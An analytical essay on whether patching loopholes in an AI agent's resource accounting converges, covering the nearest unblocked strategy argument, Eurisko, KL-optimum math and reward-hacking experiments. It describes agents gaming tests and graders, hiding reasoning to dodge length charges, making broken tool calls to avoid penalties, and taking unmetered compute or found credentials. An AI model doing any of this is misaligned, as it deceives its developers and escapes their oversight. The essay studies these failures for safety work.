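# Patching loopholes in an AI agent's resource accounting one at a time: does it converge?

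## Cost ledgers and the argument that a blocked strategy returns in a similar form

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web search or a command line and reading what they return. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which means they score the agent's attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Because attempts use money and time, developers often subtract a penalty from the score for the resources each attempt uses. A cost ledger lists the penalty for each resource, such as tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), tool calls, run time and money, but in practice it always leaves something out.

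A channel is any way of obtaining or using a resource. It is charged if the ledger records it and uncharged if not. Many uncharged channels do no harm, but some are loopholes, meaning that they let an agent earn more reward than the developer intended. A developer who discovers a loophole usually patches it by changing the ledger, the reward or the environment to close that channel or charge for it, then continues training. Repeating these steps creates a patch loop. The nearest unblocked strategy argument is that this loop has no natural end, because an agent that loses one strategy will move to the most similar one that still earns reward. Researchers have published few experiments on cost ledgers, so much of the evidence comes from related loops in which people patched tests, graders or game rules.

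### How a price becomes a change in behaviour

The model under training is a policy, a probability distribution over what it might do in a given situation. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding agent from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, describes the basic cycle: sample a problem, let the agent produce a group of rollouts, and update the model's weights according to how good the solutions are. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, their account of training a small coding agent at Microsoft Research, use eight rollouts per task. The training program compares each rollout's reward R with the rest of its group and computes an advantage:

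A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so.

Suppose four rollouts attempt the same task. Two fail and earn 0. One succeeds using few resources and earns 1, and one succeeds using more and earns 0.8 after charges. Both successes earn more than the mean of 0.45, so the update makes both more likely, especially the one that earned 1. Later in training all four succeed, two earning 1 and two earning 0.8. Once an agent has mastered a task, rewards differ between rollouts only because of resource charges. The mean is now 0.9, so the update makes the solutions that used more resources less likely, although they are correct.

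Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. Rewards of 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the two rollouts with the slightly larger penalty had failed outright. Cursor omits the division because it magnifies small differences in behaviour within groups where every rollout is equally correct. Kim and colleagues keep it but discard any group in which all rollouts had the same task result, so their penalty affects only tasks that the agent sometimes fails.

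This can happen even if the agent does not understand the ledger or aim to use fewer resources. Suppose one rollout reasons its way to an answer in 20,000 tokens, and another uses 300 tokens to write a command that searches for the answer by brute force on 64 processors. If the ledger covers only tokens, the second rollout gets a higher reward, and the training update makes it more likely.

### Ledgers in use

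Developers penalize resource use for practical reasons. MiniMax's *Forge*, a description of the Chinese AI company's training system, notes that rewarding only correctness produces agents that are correct but slow, because many tasks can be solved in several ways with very different running times. Kim and colleagues added a length penalty from the third round of training on, because their agent's reasoning grew longer with each round and made the next one more expensive.

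The penalty in Composer 2 has this form:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x is the amount of effort in a rollout, and k and q set how the curve bends. The penalty for one more unit of x is (1 + kx)^(−q), which starts at 1 and falls as x grows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the first three units add 2.0 to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add 0.3. Cursor wanted this shape because users notice every extra step on an easy request but hardly notice one more in a job that takes hundreds of tool calls.

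The company computes x as a weighted combination of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. This ledger is broad by current standards, but it covers only text and step counts. Composer 2 can run shell commands, and a command that occupies every core of the machine for ten minutes and prints one line adds about as much to x as a command that lists a directory. The formula leaves out machine time, memory, disk space and the work of any process left running in the background. This omission is a loophole only if the developer minds paying for those resources.

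The penalty in FrogNano covers less, applying only to tokens the agent generates. A successful rollout earns 1 if the agent generated no more than N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it generated a larger number n, so each doubling beyond N lowers the reward by about 0.69α. The count n includes reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls, but not tool observations (the output that tools return). Kim and colleagues cap time, turns and context length but don't otherwise penalize their use. A correct solution that hits a cap earns 0.5, and below the caps, time doesn't affect the reward. An attempt that uses its whole budget and fails earns 0, as does one that gives up immediately.

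A ledger that leaves out observations can miss a lot of input. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on training agents to make fewer tool calls, points out that an observation stays in the agent's context and the model processes it again on every later turn. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file on turn 5 of a 50-turn rollout, the model processes the file on each of the 45 later turns, for a total of 450,000 input tokens. Caching reduces the cost of this repeated input but does not eliminate it.

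These two coding agents also differ in their use of parallel tool calls. Cursor's penalty includes turns, and Cursor found that it helped the model learn to make several calls in parallel. Kim and colleagues did not penalize turns, and saw parallel calls decline over successive rounds to 1.71% of the total. Further training on rollouts with multiple calls cut the average solution from 53.5 steps to 36.6, but lowered the score on a standard coding benchmark by about two points. The two teams trained different models on different tasks, and neither isolated the cause, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on what the ledger counts.

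*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, trained at NVIDIA, that delegates parts of a task to other models, some far larger than itself. A ledger that counted only the agent's own tokens would miss almost all of the delegated work, so the team converts the tokens of all the models involved into money at commercial prices and penalizes elapsed time separately. This closes the most obvious loophole for such an agent. But the monetary cost still depends on token counts, so a script that the agent runs in its code interpreter registers only as elapsed time, which doesn't show how many processors the script used.

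Penalties on resource use can also push an agent too far. In *CARE-PO*'s experiments, a 27-billion-parameter agent under a conventional efficiency reward drifted towards making no tool calls partway through training. Making no calls minimises the recorded tool use, regardless of how it affects the answers.

Cursor watches for side effects of this kind and adds further rewards when it finds them. At one point the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. It also tended to collapse to using the terminal for everything. The report does not attribute either habit to the length penalty. A shift of reasoning from thinking tokens into comments is what one would expect if the penalty were the cause, but comments still count as tool-call tokens, so the shift would reduce the penalty only if those tokens carried a lower weight.

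### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, set out the general argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. His example is a deliberately naive project in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the garbage. With more computing power, it discovers that it could give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, and a slightly more capable version turns to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it starts looking for a new one. They penalise the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise drugs for voluntary use. After the last patch, it goes back to helping with the garbage. All seems well until the AI has become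 too capable for anyone to edit and finds that it could alter brains directly.

In round i, the AI has preferences U_i, and the best attainable outcome under them is X_i, which the programmers dislike. The programmers add a penalty P_i, giving the AI new preferences U_(i+1), and its behaviour then looks acceptable. When more strategies later become available to the AI, the new optimum X_(i+1) closely resembles X_i, with the smallest change that avoids P_i. This happens because outcomes similar to X_i share most of the features that made it score well.

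In this account, the misbehaviour returns when the AI gains new options, which may be long after the patch. Tests run in the meantime would not reveal a problem.

Yudkowsky expects a blocked strategy to return in a similar form under three conditions, and Arbital gives an example for each. First, a search must apply the same criterion again after the block. An agent that chooses actions by their consequences does this, since another action may lead to the same result. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can list all the relevant neighbours of the blocked strategy. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a player who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is equivalent to it. Third, the developers must lack what Yudkowsky calls an absolute identification of value, a specification that settles every case. Chess is rich, but its rules specify exactly which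 positions are won, so nobody has to patch a chess program's definition of winning move by move.

Yudkowsky argues that the point of a prohibition is harder to convey through a few examples than it feels, even to a capable system. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary, which a handful of labelled examples will not determine. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, gives the simpler example of a cleaning robot that is forbidden to break white vases and then breaks a blue one. If the programmers also forbid it to break blue vases, it can still break red ones. Armstrong asks whether an AI could learn from several such patches what they have in common and stop breaking vases altogether.

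In the comments on the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano accepts the reasoning but doubts that it will matter much. To him, a system that maximises something subject to ad hoc penalties looks "totally doomed", and he expects sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky thinks they disagree about whether advanced agents will be maximisers over a rich space of options, and he thinks they will be.

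Developers have built the kind of system for resource accounting that Christiano thought unlikely. Cursor trains a commercial product with a task reward minus a list of penalties, and adds new terms whenever something goes wrong. But Christiano's objection applied to goals that nobody can define explicitly, and a token count is explicit. It is not obvious that computing resources form a rich domain in Yudkowsky's sense, since a machine has only so many parts to meter. The argument also leaves open how many rounds of patching to expect and how many resources each new optimum uses compared with the previous one, both of which matter a great deal to anyone running a patch loop.

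### Eurisko and the fuel tenders

A real sequence of this kind took place in a war game in 1981 and 1982. Douglas Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes how the program of that name, which he wrote at Stanford University, designed fleets for the national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player could spend an imaginary trillion credits on up to about 100 ships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules on costs and constraints. Eurisko changed its designs, simulated battles between them and drew general design rules from the results. It searched a very large space, always by the single criterion of victory, but did not use reinforcement learning in the modern sense.

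One constraint was that ships holding at least 10% of the fleet's fuel tonnage had to be able to refuel the others, and these tenders stayed back from the battle. Whoever wrote the rule evidently had supply ships in mind. Eurisko had a heuristic of letting two separate roles coincide, which led to the idea of using warships as the tenders. Its fleet, which won, swapped damaged front-line ships for fresh ones from the rear. The rules allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation, late in a battle.

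The directors then changed the rules. They prohibited repairs to damaged ships, and trading places was no longer instantaneous. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a damaged ship fire on and sink itself so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Eurisko won again in 1982. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the directors had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that this would have been too little time in the first year, but that by 1982 the program had learned heuristics general enough to carry over to the new rules. The directors said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won a third time, and Lenat withdrew it.

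The case is better evidence that exploits return after a patch than that they return in a similar form. The self-sinking ship closely resembles the swap, since both deal with the burden of damaged ships. But the fleets as a whole were almost opposites. Lenat reports that most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour at all. The rule of thumb that survived the patch was to choose designs close to an extreme but not quite at it. The evidence also covers only one game over two years, and it comes from Lenat, who wrote the program, reviewed its runs after every twelve hours or so of computing, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win.

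### What it would mean for patching to converge

The tournament loop stopped because the player left, which is not convergence. For an agent in training, convergence of a patch loop can mean that developers find no new loopholes, that uncharged resource use falls to a negligible amount, or that the policy stops favouring loopholes. Anyone who claims that patching works has to specify which of these they mean, because each can hold without the others.

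Developers may stop finding loopholes because they have stopped looking, or because their monitoring cannot detect the remaining channels, while uncharged use is as high as ever. New loopholes may also keep turning up throughout training but be worth so little that the total hardly matters. And the policy can keep trying a channel that has been firmly shut. Kim and colleagues observed something close to this in a study of cheating on tests rather than uncharged resource use. Their infrastructure blocked every confirmed attempt, for example by restoring test files that the agent had overwritten, so no solution got its score from a hack. Attempts still continued across the training rounds, at around 2 to 3% of rollouts.

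## Where an agent's behaviour goes when one channel is closed

The probabilities of everything a policy might do add up to one, so if a patch makes one strategy worthless, further training moves its probability to honest work, other loopholes, or both. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows how much goes to each under idealised conditions.

### The optimum when training penalises change

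Many training objectives include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of P(a)/P0(a) for each option a, where P0(a) is the option's probability under the starting model and P(a) its probability now. Then average these logarithms over what the policy now does. The result is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Training maximises

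average reward − b × KL(P, P0)

The number b sets how much drift costs. A small b means strong optimization, because the policy can move a long way for a little extra reward. The best policy under this objective is

P(a) = P0(a) exp(R(a)/b) / Z

where R(a) is the average reward for option a and Z is the sum of P0(a) exp(R(a)/b) over all options.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that the policy above, P*, is the unique optimum. Writing out the KL divergence between any policy P and P* shows that the objective equals b ln Z − b × KL(P, P*). The first term is the same for every P, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when P and P* are identical. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman traces it through control theory in the 2000s and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered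 it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses calculus to derive it from the condition that R(a) − b ln(P(a)/P0(a)) has the same value for every option at the optimum. An option with a higher reward than the others gains probability until the drift penalty cancels its advantage.

An option's weight is P0(a) exp(R(a)/b), and its share of behaviour is its weight divided by the total weight of all options. Removing an option takes its weight out of the total, so the remaining shares all grow by the same factor and their ratios don't change. If a policy at its optimum uses a second loophole three times as often as it does honest work, it will still do so after a patch closes the first loophole, even if the second loophole and honest work were both rare before.

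Channel i outweighs honest work when

R_i − R_honest > b ln(P0(honest)/P0(i))

The left side is the extra reward from using the channel. The right side grows slowly as the channel becomes rarer in the starting model. Making a channel ten times rarer raises the extra reward it needs by only 2.3b.

Most patches lower a channel's reward without making the channel impossible to use. The channel keeps a small probability, so a weakly optimized policy will still try it occasionally. Once the penalty has made that probability negligible, a larger penalty does not change where the rest of the probability goes.

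### A constructed example with three loopholes

In this example with invented numbers, honest work has a starting probability of 0.989 and earns 1.0. Channel A has a starting probability of 0.01 and earns 1.5, B has 0.00099 and earns 1.4, and C has 0.00001 and earns 1.3. The table gives each option's share at the optimum for three values of b, as a developer closes A and then B.

| b | Closed | Honest work | A | B | C |
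|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 97.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | <0.1% |
| 0.5 | A | 99.8% | – | 0.2% | <0.1% |
| 0.5 | A, B | >99.9% | – | – | <0.1% |
| 0.05 | none | 0.4% | 98.2% | 1.3% | <0.1% |
| 0.05 | A | 25.1% | – | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | A, B | 99.6% | – | – | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | none | <0.1% | 99.9% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.02 | A | <0.1% | – | >99.9% | <0.1% |
| 0.02 | A, B | 2.9% | – | – | 97.1% |

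Honest work dominates without any patch at b = 0.5, after two patches at b = 0.05, and after three at b = 0.02. The inequality implies that A outweighs honest work when b is below 0.109, B when b is below 0.058, and C when b is below 0.026. The environment and its loopholes are the same in every case, so the number of patches needed depends on the training as well as on the number of loopholes.

At b = 0.02, the first two patches barely reduce the total share of loophole use, which stays near 100% after the first and falls to 97.1% after the second. The third patch eliminates it. A long run of patches without visible progress therefore doesn't show whether the loop is about to converge, meaning that the policy stops favouring loopholes, or still has a hundred channels left.

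A patch that closes only part of a channel reduces its use less than one might expect. Suppose A consists of ten variants of one trick, each with a starting probability of 0.001, and the patch closes nine of them. At b = 0.05, A's share falls only from 98.2% to 84.8%. The surviving variant started out ten times rarer than A as a whole, but it has the same reward of 1.5, so the exponential term multiplies its probability by the same large factor.

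### Substitution in coding experiments

Several teams have closed one way of cheating and recorded what the policy did next. None of these experiments involved a resource ledger, but the training process is the same.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game. The model receives some integers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each integer once and equals the target. It returns a solution file and a test file, and earns the full reward if the solution passes its own test. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the check on which integers it used, or by substituting an easier problem. The starting model used these methods in 2.0%, 1.6% and 0.8% of attempts, respectively.

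Ordinary training made the always-passing test the most common behaviour. When the team penalised only that hack, the policy stopped using it and instead deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. The result was much the same for every penalty size they tried, as expected if the penalty only had to make the first hack's weight negligible. Deleting the check was the more likely of the two remaining hacks. The formula predicts a two-to-one ratio between them if they earned the same average reward, but the actual split was more lopsided. All hacks together made up about 28% of attempts, which leaves only about 2% for the other hack.

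In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) patched exploits that a 14-billion-parameter coding model was already using. The model could cheat on its tests by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by exiting before a test could fail, or by adding a file that changes how the test program runs. At around step 180, when 40% of attempts contained hacks, they made three copies of the model and closed a different pair of exploits for each, without notifying the model. Sixty steps later, the remaining exploit appeared in 61%, 54% or 49% of attempts, depending on the exploit, and made up 85 to 91% of all hacks. Without patches, the total hack rate levelled off near 65%, so closing two of the three exploits reduced hacking only modestly.

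Patching works much better on a model that has finished training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that hardening the test environment cut exploits by existing models from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while task success stayed at about 83%. These models solved most tasks honestly and had no further training that could have made a surviving exploit more common. A patch will therefore look more effective if a developer tests it on the current model than if they resume training.

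### A patch can raise true consumption

A developer who patches loopholes in an agent's resource accounting one at a time cares about the agent's total resource use as well as the share of its attempts that use a loophole. One can rise while the other falls.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and needs 100 units of work, charged at 0.002 per unit. The agent can do the same work through any of three uncharged channels, D, E and F. These are less efficient and less reliable, and the lower reliability reduces the average reward by 0.05, 0.12 and 0.25 respectively.

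| Option | Units used | Reward at 0.002 per unit | Reward at 0.004 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged work | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | 200 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| E | 500 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| F | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If optimization is strong enough that the agent always takes the option with the highest reward, then at the lower price it starts with D and uses 200 units. When the developer closes D, the agent moves to E and true use rises to 500. Closing E returns it to charged work and 100 units, because F would earn it less. The ledger records 0 units under D, 0 under E and 100 for the charged work, so recorded use rises when closing E cuts true use from 500 units to 100.

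If an uncharged unit also costs the developer 0.002, an average attempt is worth 0.55 before the first patch and −0.12 after it, so a developer who stopped there would have done better to leave D open.

Consumption doesn't have to rise in this way. If D used 1,000 units and F used 200, each patch would reduce consumption. But the agent chooses between uncharged channels by their reward, which by definition leaves out how much of the resource they use, so nothing in training favours the channel that uses less.

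The developer could also charge for D instead of closing it. The agent would prefer D to charged work until D's price reached 0.00075 per unit, but it would prefer E to D once that price passed 0.00035, about a sixth of the price of recorded work. Even a low price on D could therefore move the agent to E, which uses two and a half times as much.

### The price sets the incentive to leave the ledger

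Doubling the penalty on charged work to 0.004 lowers its reward to 0.60, which makes F worthwhile too. Closing the channels one by one now results in true use of 200, 500, 1,000 and finally 100 units. The higher penalty was presumably meant to save resources, but it adds a patch to the loop and doubles peak use.

Suppose a task needs n units of charged work at price p, and using channel i reduces reliability by d_i. Under very strong optimization, the channel is worth using when pn > d_i. With n = 100, D becomes worthwhile above a price of 0.0005, E above 0.0012 and F above 0.0025. Below 0.0005, the agent has no reason to move work off the ledger, but also little reason to economise.

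Task size matters as much as the penalty per unit. At a penalty of 0.002 per unit, and if the loss of reliability does not depend on task size, D becomes worthwhile for the agent on tasks that need more than 25 units, E above 60 and F above 125. A developer who tests a ledger on small tasks could therefore find no loopholes, then find three on large ones. A penalty that flattens as effort grows, like Cursor's, weakens this effect because the total penalty rises more slowly on large tasks.

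Weaker optimization protects rare channels from discovery by the policy. Combining the two examples, channel i outweighs charged work when

pn > d_i + b ln(P0(honest)/P0(i))

If D, E and F have the same starting probabilities as A, B and C, and b is 0.02, the prices at which they outweigh charged work rise to about 0.0014, 0.0026 and 0.0048, respectively. At the original price of 0.002, only D outweighs charged work. Closing D then cuts average use from 196 units to 121, whereas under very strong optimization it would have raised average use to 500.

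Some training schemes automatically raise the penalty for overspending. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares a range of rewards for agents with a fixed budget. One increases the penalty the more often the policy exceeds the budget, and another learns a penalty for exceeding it and adds a second penalty proportional to the excess. By the inequality above, if an agent kept overspending under such a scheme, the rising penalty would make one unpenalised channel after another worth using. Once the agent switched, its recorded overspending would fall and the penalty would stop rising, just as if it had learned to economise.

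Models that can either reason at length or answer directly provide a real example of an undercharged channel. Developers want them to skip the reasoning on easy questions, so they give a higher reward for a correct answer under the "non-thinking" label. This difference in reward acts as a charge for reasoning, but *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes how a model can avoid it by choosing the non-thinking label and reasoning anyway. An earlier patch limited this hidden reasoning without closing the channel. It capped the number of tokens allowed under the non-thinking label, with the same cap for every question. A cap low enough to expose hidden reasoning on simple questions is too low for genuine direct answers to complex ones, but raising it to fit those answers lets through nearly all the hidden reasoning on simple questions.

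An agent can respond to a charge without exploiting a loophole. In an experiment in *Learning When to Plan* (2025), agents penalised 0.001 or 0.005 per token of explicit planning planned less often and more briefly, yet their scores hardly changed. The paper suggests that with enough training the agents no longer needed to write their plans down, because the policy had absorbed them. If so, the planning moved to an uncharged channel at no loss to the developer, and the penalty served its purpose. Quality can also suffer. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that too large a length penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero. Answers then become shorter than the model needs to solve the problem, and accuracy collapses. In the ledger example, a charge of 0.01 per unit cancels the value of the charged work, so at any higher charge an agent without an uncharged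 channel would do better not to try.

### Three meanings of "nearest"

The formula contains no measure of how similar two strategies are, so when A is closed, B gains because of its starting probability and reward, whether or not it works like A. The original argument is less clear on this. Arbital writes that after a penalty, "the next-best thing to do may be a very similar thing", but the next-best strategy need not be a similar one. Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* defines the problem by closeness to the banned strategy alone. The "nearest" unblocked strategy could therefore mean the one most likely under the starting model, most similar in mechanism, or next-highest in reward.

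In the first constructed example, the likeliest channel at every step also has the highest reward. If the starting probabilities of B and C are swapped, B has a reward of 1.4 and a starting probability of 0.00001, while C has a reward of 1.3 and a starting probability of 0.00099. After A closes, C outweighs B if b is above 0.022, because weak optimization favours the channel that was likelier at the start. When b is lower, optimization is strong enough that B's higher reward makes it outweigh C.

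Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what decides which loophole a model exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that is only a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". The starting model produced these patterns too rarely for training to pick them up, so the researchers added 14 of them to its earlier training data at different rates. They defined a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the starting model produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. Of 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the starting model produced most often in only 2.

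In four further runs, the team imitated a patch by rejecting one pattern outright. In two of them, they rejected the pattern the judge accepted most readily. This did not change which pattern the policy exploited, because it had been using a different one even without the patch. In the other two, they rejected the pattern the policy had exploited in the original runs. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. In one of these, the replacement was the pattern with the next-highest exposure. In the other, it was the third in line, because the judge accepted the expected replacement only slightly more often than the policy's average answer, which left little to reinforce.

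Reward mattered more as training went on. In six further runs with two added patterns each, the policy always exploited the higher-exposure pattern first. But in three of them it had switched by step 300 to the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often. The experiment used one small model and short strings of text, whereas an agent may need many steps to find a resource the accounting doesn't cover. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants to predict the next loophole should estimate both how often the current model tries each one and how often the attempt would earn a reward, because neither was a reliable predictor alone.

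Similarity of mechanism indirectly influences which exploit an agent turns to next. Strategies that work in the same way tend to earn similar rewards, and a patch often misses some variants of the trick it targets, as with the ten variants of A. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found this in simulated rule systems that the researchers kept amending as a model exploited them. In environments based on pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, later exploits kept the mechanism of earlier ones and adapted to the wording of the patches. The paper attributes this to the fact that many patches addressed the visible form of the exploit and left its cause in place.

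Cursor reports two different ways its coding agent learned to avoid a bad score by producing nothing to score. The company originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures. At one point, the agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor does not establish that closing the first loophole led to the second.

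Training that rewards one exploit can also make an agent more likely to use similar ones. The unpatched model of Ward and colleagues had learned to rewrite tests in the arithmetic game. On a different set of programming problems, it wrote the expected answers directly into its solutions in 31.2% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for the starting model. This trick was not possible in the arithmetic game, so training could not have rewarded it. Leaving a loophole open for a while may therefore make similar exploits more likely before anyone patches it.

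When one channel is closed, the remaining strategy most similar to it can be very different from the one with the highest reward. Suppose an agent has been hiding its reasoning in code comments, and the developer starts counting comments in full toward the agent's resource use. The most similar strategy would be to hide the reasoning in variable names or log messages, but the most rewarding one left might be a brute-force search on every processor in the machine. A developer who checks only for hidden text will miss the search.

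### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to its optimum. Real training stops earlier, and many teams do not use the KL penalty, including Lyu and colleagues, and Ward and colleagues for their 8-billion-parameter model. Without the penalty, the optimum is the highest-reward option, however rare it was at the start, and the policy stays near its starting model only because the number of updates is limited.

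An unfinished run can get stuck on a channel that is not the best. In one of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that the judge accepted more often never took over, because it disappeared from the policy's outputs before training could reinforce it. The formula gives every option with a positive starting probability its proper share, but a training update can reinforce only what the policy samples, however high the reward for an unsampled channel would be.

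For the same reason, an open loophole can keep others from developing. An update reinforces a rollout only if its reward is above its group's average. While nearly every rollout uses A and gets 1.5, a rare one that uses B and gets 1.4 is below average, so training makes B rarer. After a patch closes A, the average falls and 1.4 is well above it. Ward and colleagues observed the first half of this pattern in runs where the always-passing test was still rewarded, as the other two hacks did not spread. Penalising the always-passing test led to the 26% described above. A developer who looks for signs of a second loophole before patching the first may therefore see its use declining.

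An agent's behaviour also depends on the order of its earlier training, which would not matter at a true optimum. Beigi and colleagues trained their hacking model for 80 steps on a reward that it could not cheat, and hacks fell to 3% of attempts. When they restored the flawed reward, the model was again hacking in a quarter of its attempts within 22 steps. The original model had taken 164 steps to reach that rate.

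## Whether the list of uncharged channels runs out

In the constructed examples, patching had to end because there were only three loopholes. Yudkowsky assumes a rich domain in which no specification settles every case. Human happiness fits that description, but computing resources fit it only partly.

### What a meter can and cannot count

An agent with a command line has an unlimited number of ways to keep a processor busy, so no list of these channels can be complete. It can run a brute-force search, compile a large program, repeat a test suite thousands of times or start a process that carries on after the attempt ends. But all of these use the same few measurable quantities, such as power and memory. A reading of a machine's total energy use, for example, includes the energy used by programs that nobody thought of.

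Money is similar, because a cloud provider's invoice determines how much an agent spent with that provider and doesn't just estimate it. By contrast, any measure of happiness, such as smiles or survey answers, only approximates what the programmers meant.

Physical measurement has limits too. A power meter measures only the machines connected to it, so it misses the electricity used when an agent sends its work to a free web service. On a shared machine, the developer also has to work out how much of the total each attempt used. A developer can make steady progress on these problems, which are practical ones of where to put meters and how to read them.

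Credentials, favours, access and future options are harder to meter. Suppose an agent finds a password in a configuration file. Copying it takes a few bytes and leaves the original in place, so there is no drop for a meter to record. The password's value depends on which accounts it opens and whether anyone revokes it. An agent that asks one of the developer's colleagues to approve a change uses up some of that person's time, and perhaps some of their willingness to help again. An agent that deletes an old backup lowers its recorded disk use but removes the option of restoring the data. A developer can log such events, but the log won't show how much was used up or lost each time. Some of this may become measurable later. If the agent uses the password to rent machines, the rent will appear on a bill, though possibly somebody else's, and long after training has rewarded the attempt.

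A developer could therefore plausibly account for all the energy, bytes and money used inside a boundary it controls. The original argument still mostly holds for the other resources.

### What happens to resources the ledger omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies incomplete objectives in a general mathematical model where the world has L attributes and a human wants more of each. A constraint limits what is possible, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The human gives a robot a proxy, an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

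In a ledger, the attributes would be completed work and the amount of each resource left unspent. The proxy covers the work and the charged resources. Theorem 1 of the paper states that if optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the slack to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so optimization could not have converged. An agent charged only for tokens would thus end up using every processor and all the memory it could reach.

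This assumes that more of an uncharged resource always increases the agent's reward. But a coding agent's reward usually has a ceiling. Once the agent passes the tests with hardly any charged tokens, ten more processors wouldn't increase its reward, so it has no incentive to use them. Uncharged use will probably rise until it stops increasing the reward, which may be well short of everything available.

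Theorem 1 also leaves open how much harm results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing any attribute far enough must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and some missing attribute must have a low enough floor. A cap on a resource limits how low its floor can be. An agent limited to 64 processors for ten minutes can waste at most 640 processor-minutes per attempt, whether or not the ledger records them. The harm from a stolen password has no comparable limit, so the resources that are hardest to measure may also have the lowest floors.

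Their numerical example, about a system that recommends content, has four equally valuable attributes whose squares may add up to at most 100. The same numbers can describe an agent's resource ledger. Suppose the agent does a fixed amount of work and leaves 1 unit of tokens, 1 of tool calls, 7 of processor time and 7 of memory unspent, for a total value of 16 to the developer. The ledger charges only for tokens and tool calls, so the agent learns to save both equally by using more processor time and memory, also in equal amounts. The total rises to 20 when all four stand at 5, then falls to 14.1, below its value before training, when the agent has used up all the processor time and memory.

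### When repeated updates keep working

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, which makes their model a patch loop. If the robot can waste resources freely, no choice of proxy guarantees an improvement, and the human gets the best guaranteed outcome by switching the robot off immediately. But they prove that true utility rises in every round if the robot is efficient, the proxy contains the right attributes and the robot moves slowly enough.

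An efficient robot changes the world only as much as it must to achieve its gain in the proxy. Such an agent would use uncharged processor time only when that saved tokens or improved the result. Ordinary training doesn't produce this efficiency, because leaving a pointless, uncharged process running doesn't lower the reward.

The right attributes are those with the highest sensitivity, which the paper defines as

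(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

Here U is the human's utility, s_i is the amount of attribute i, and C is the constraint function. The ratio is the utility gained from a little more of the attribute per unit of slack it uses. In the ledger example it equals 1/(2s_i), so it starts at 0.5 for tokens and tool calls and about 0.07 for processor time and memory. Charging for tokens and tool calls is correct at that stage. When all four amounts reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and keeping the same ledger past that point makes the developer worse off. A ledger can therefore become wrong because it worked, even if the agent finds no new loophole.

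Under the speed limit, the robot must stay in the region where the ranking holds until the human next updates the proxy. For an agent in training, the developer would have to audit resource use before the policy had changed much.

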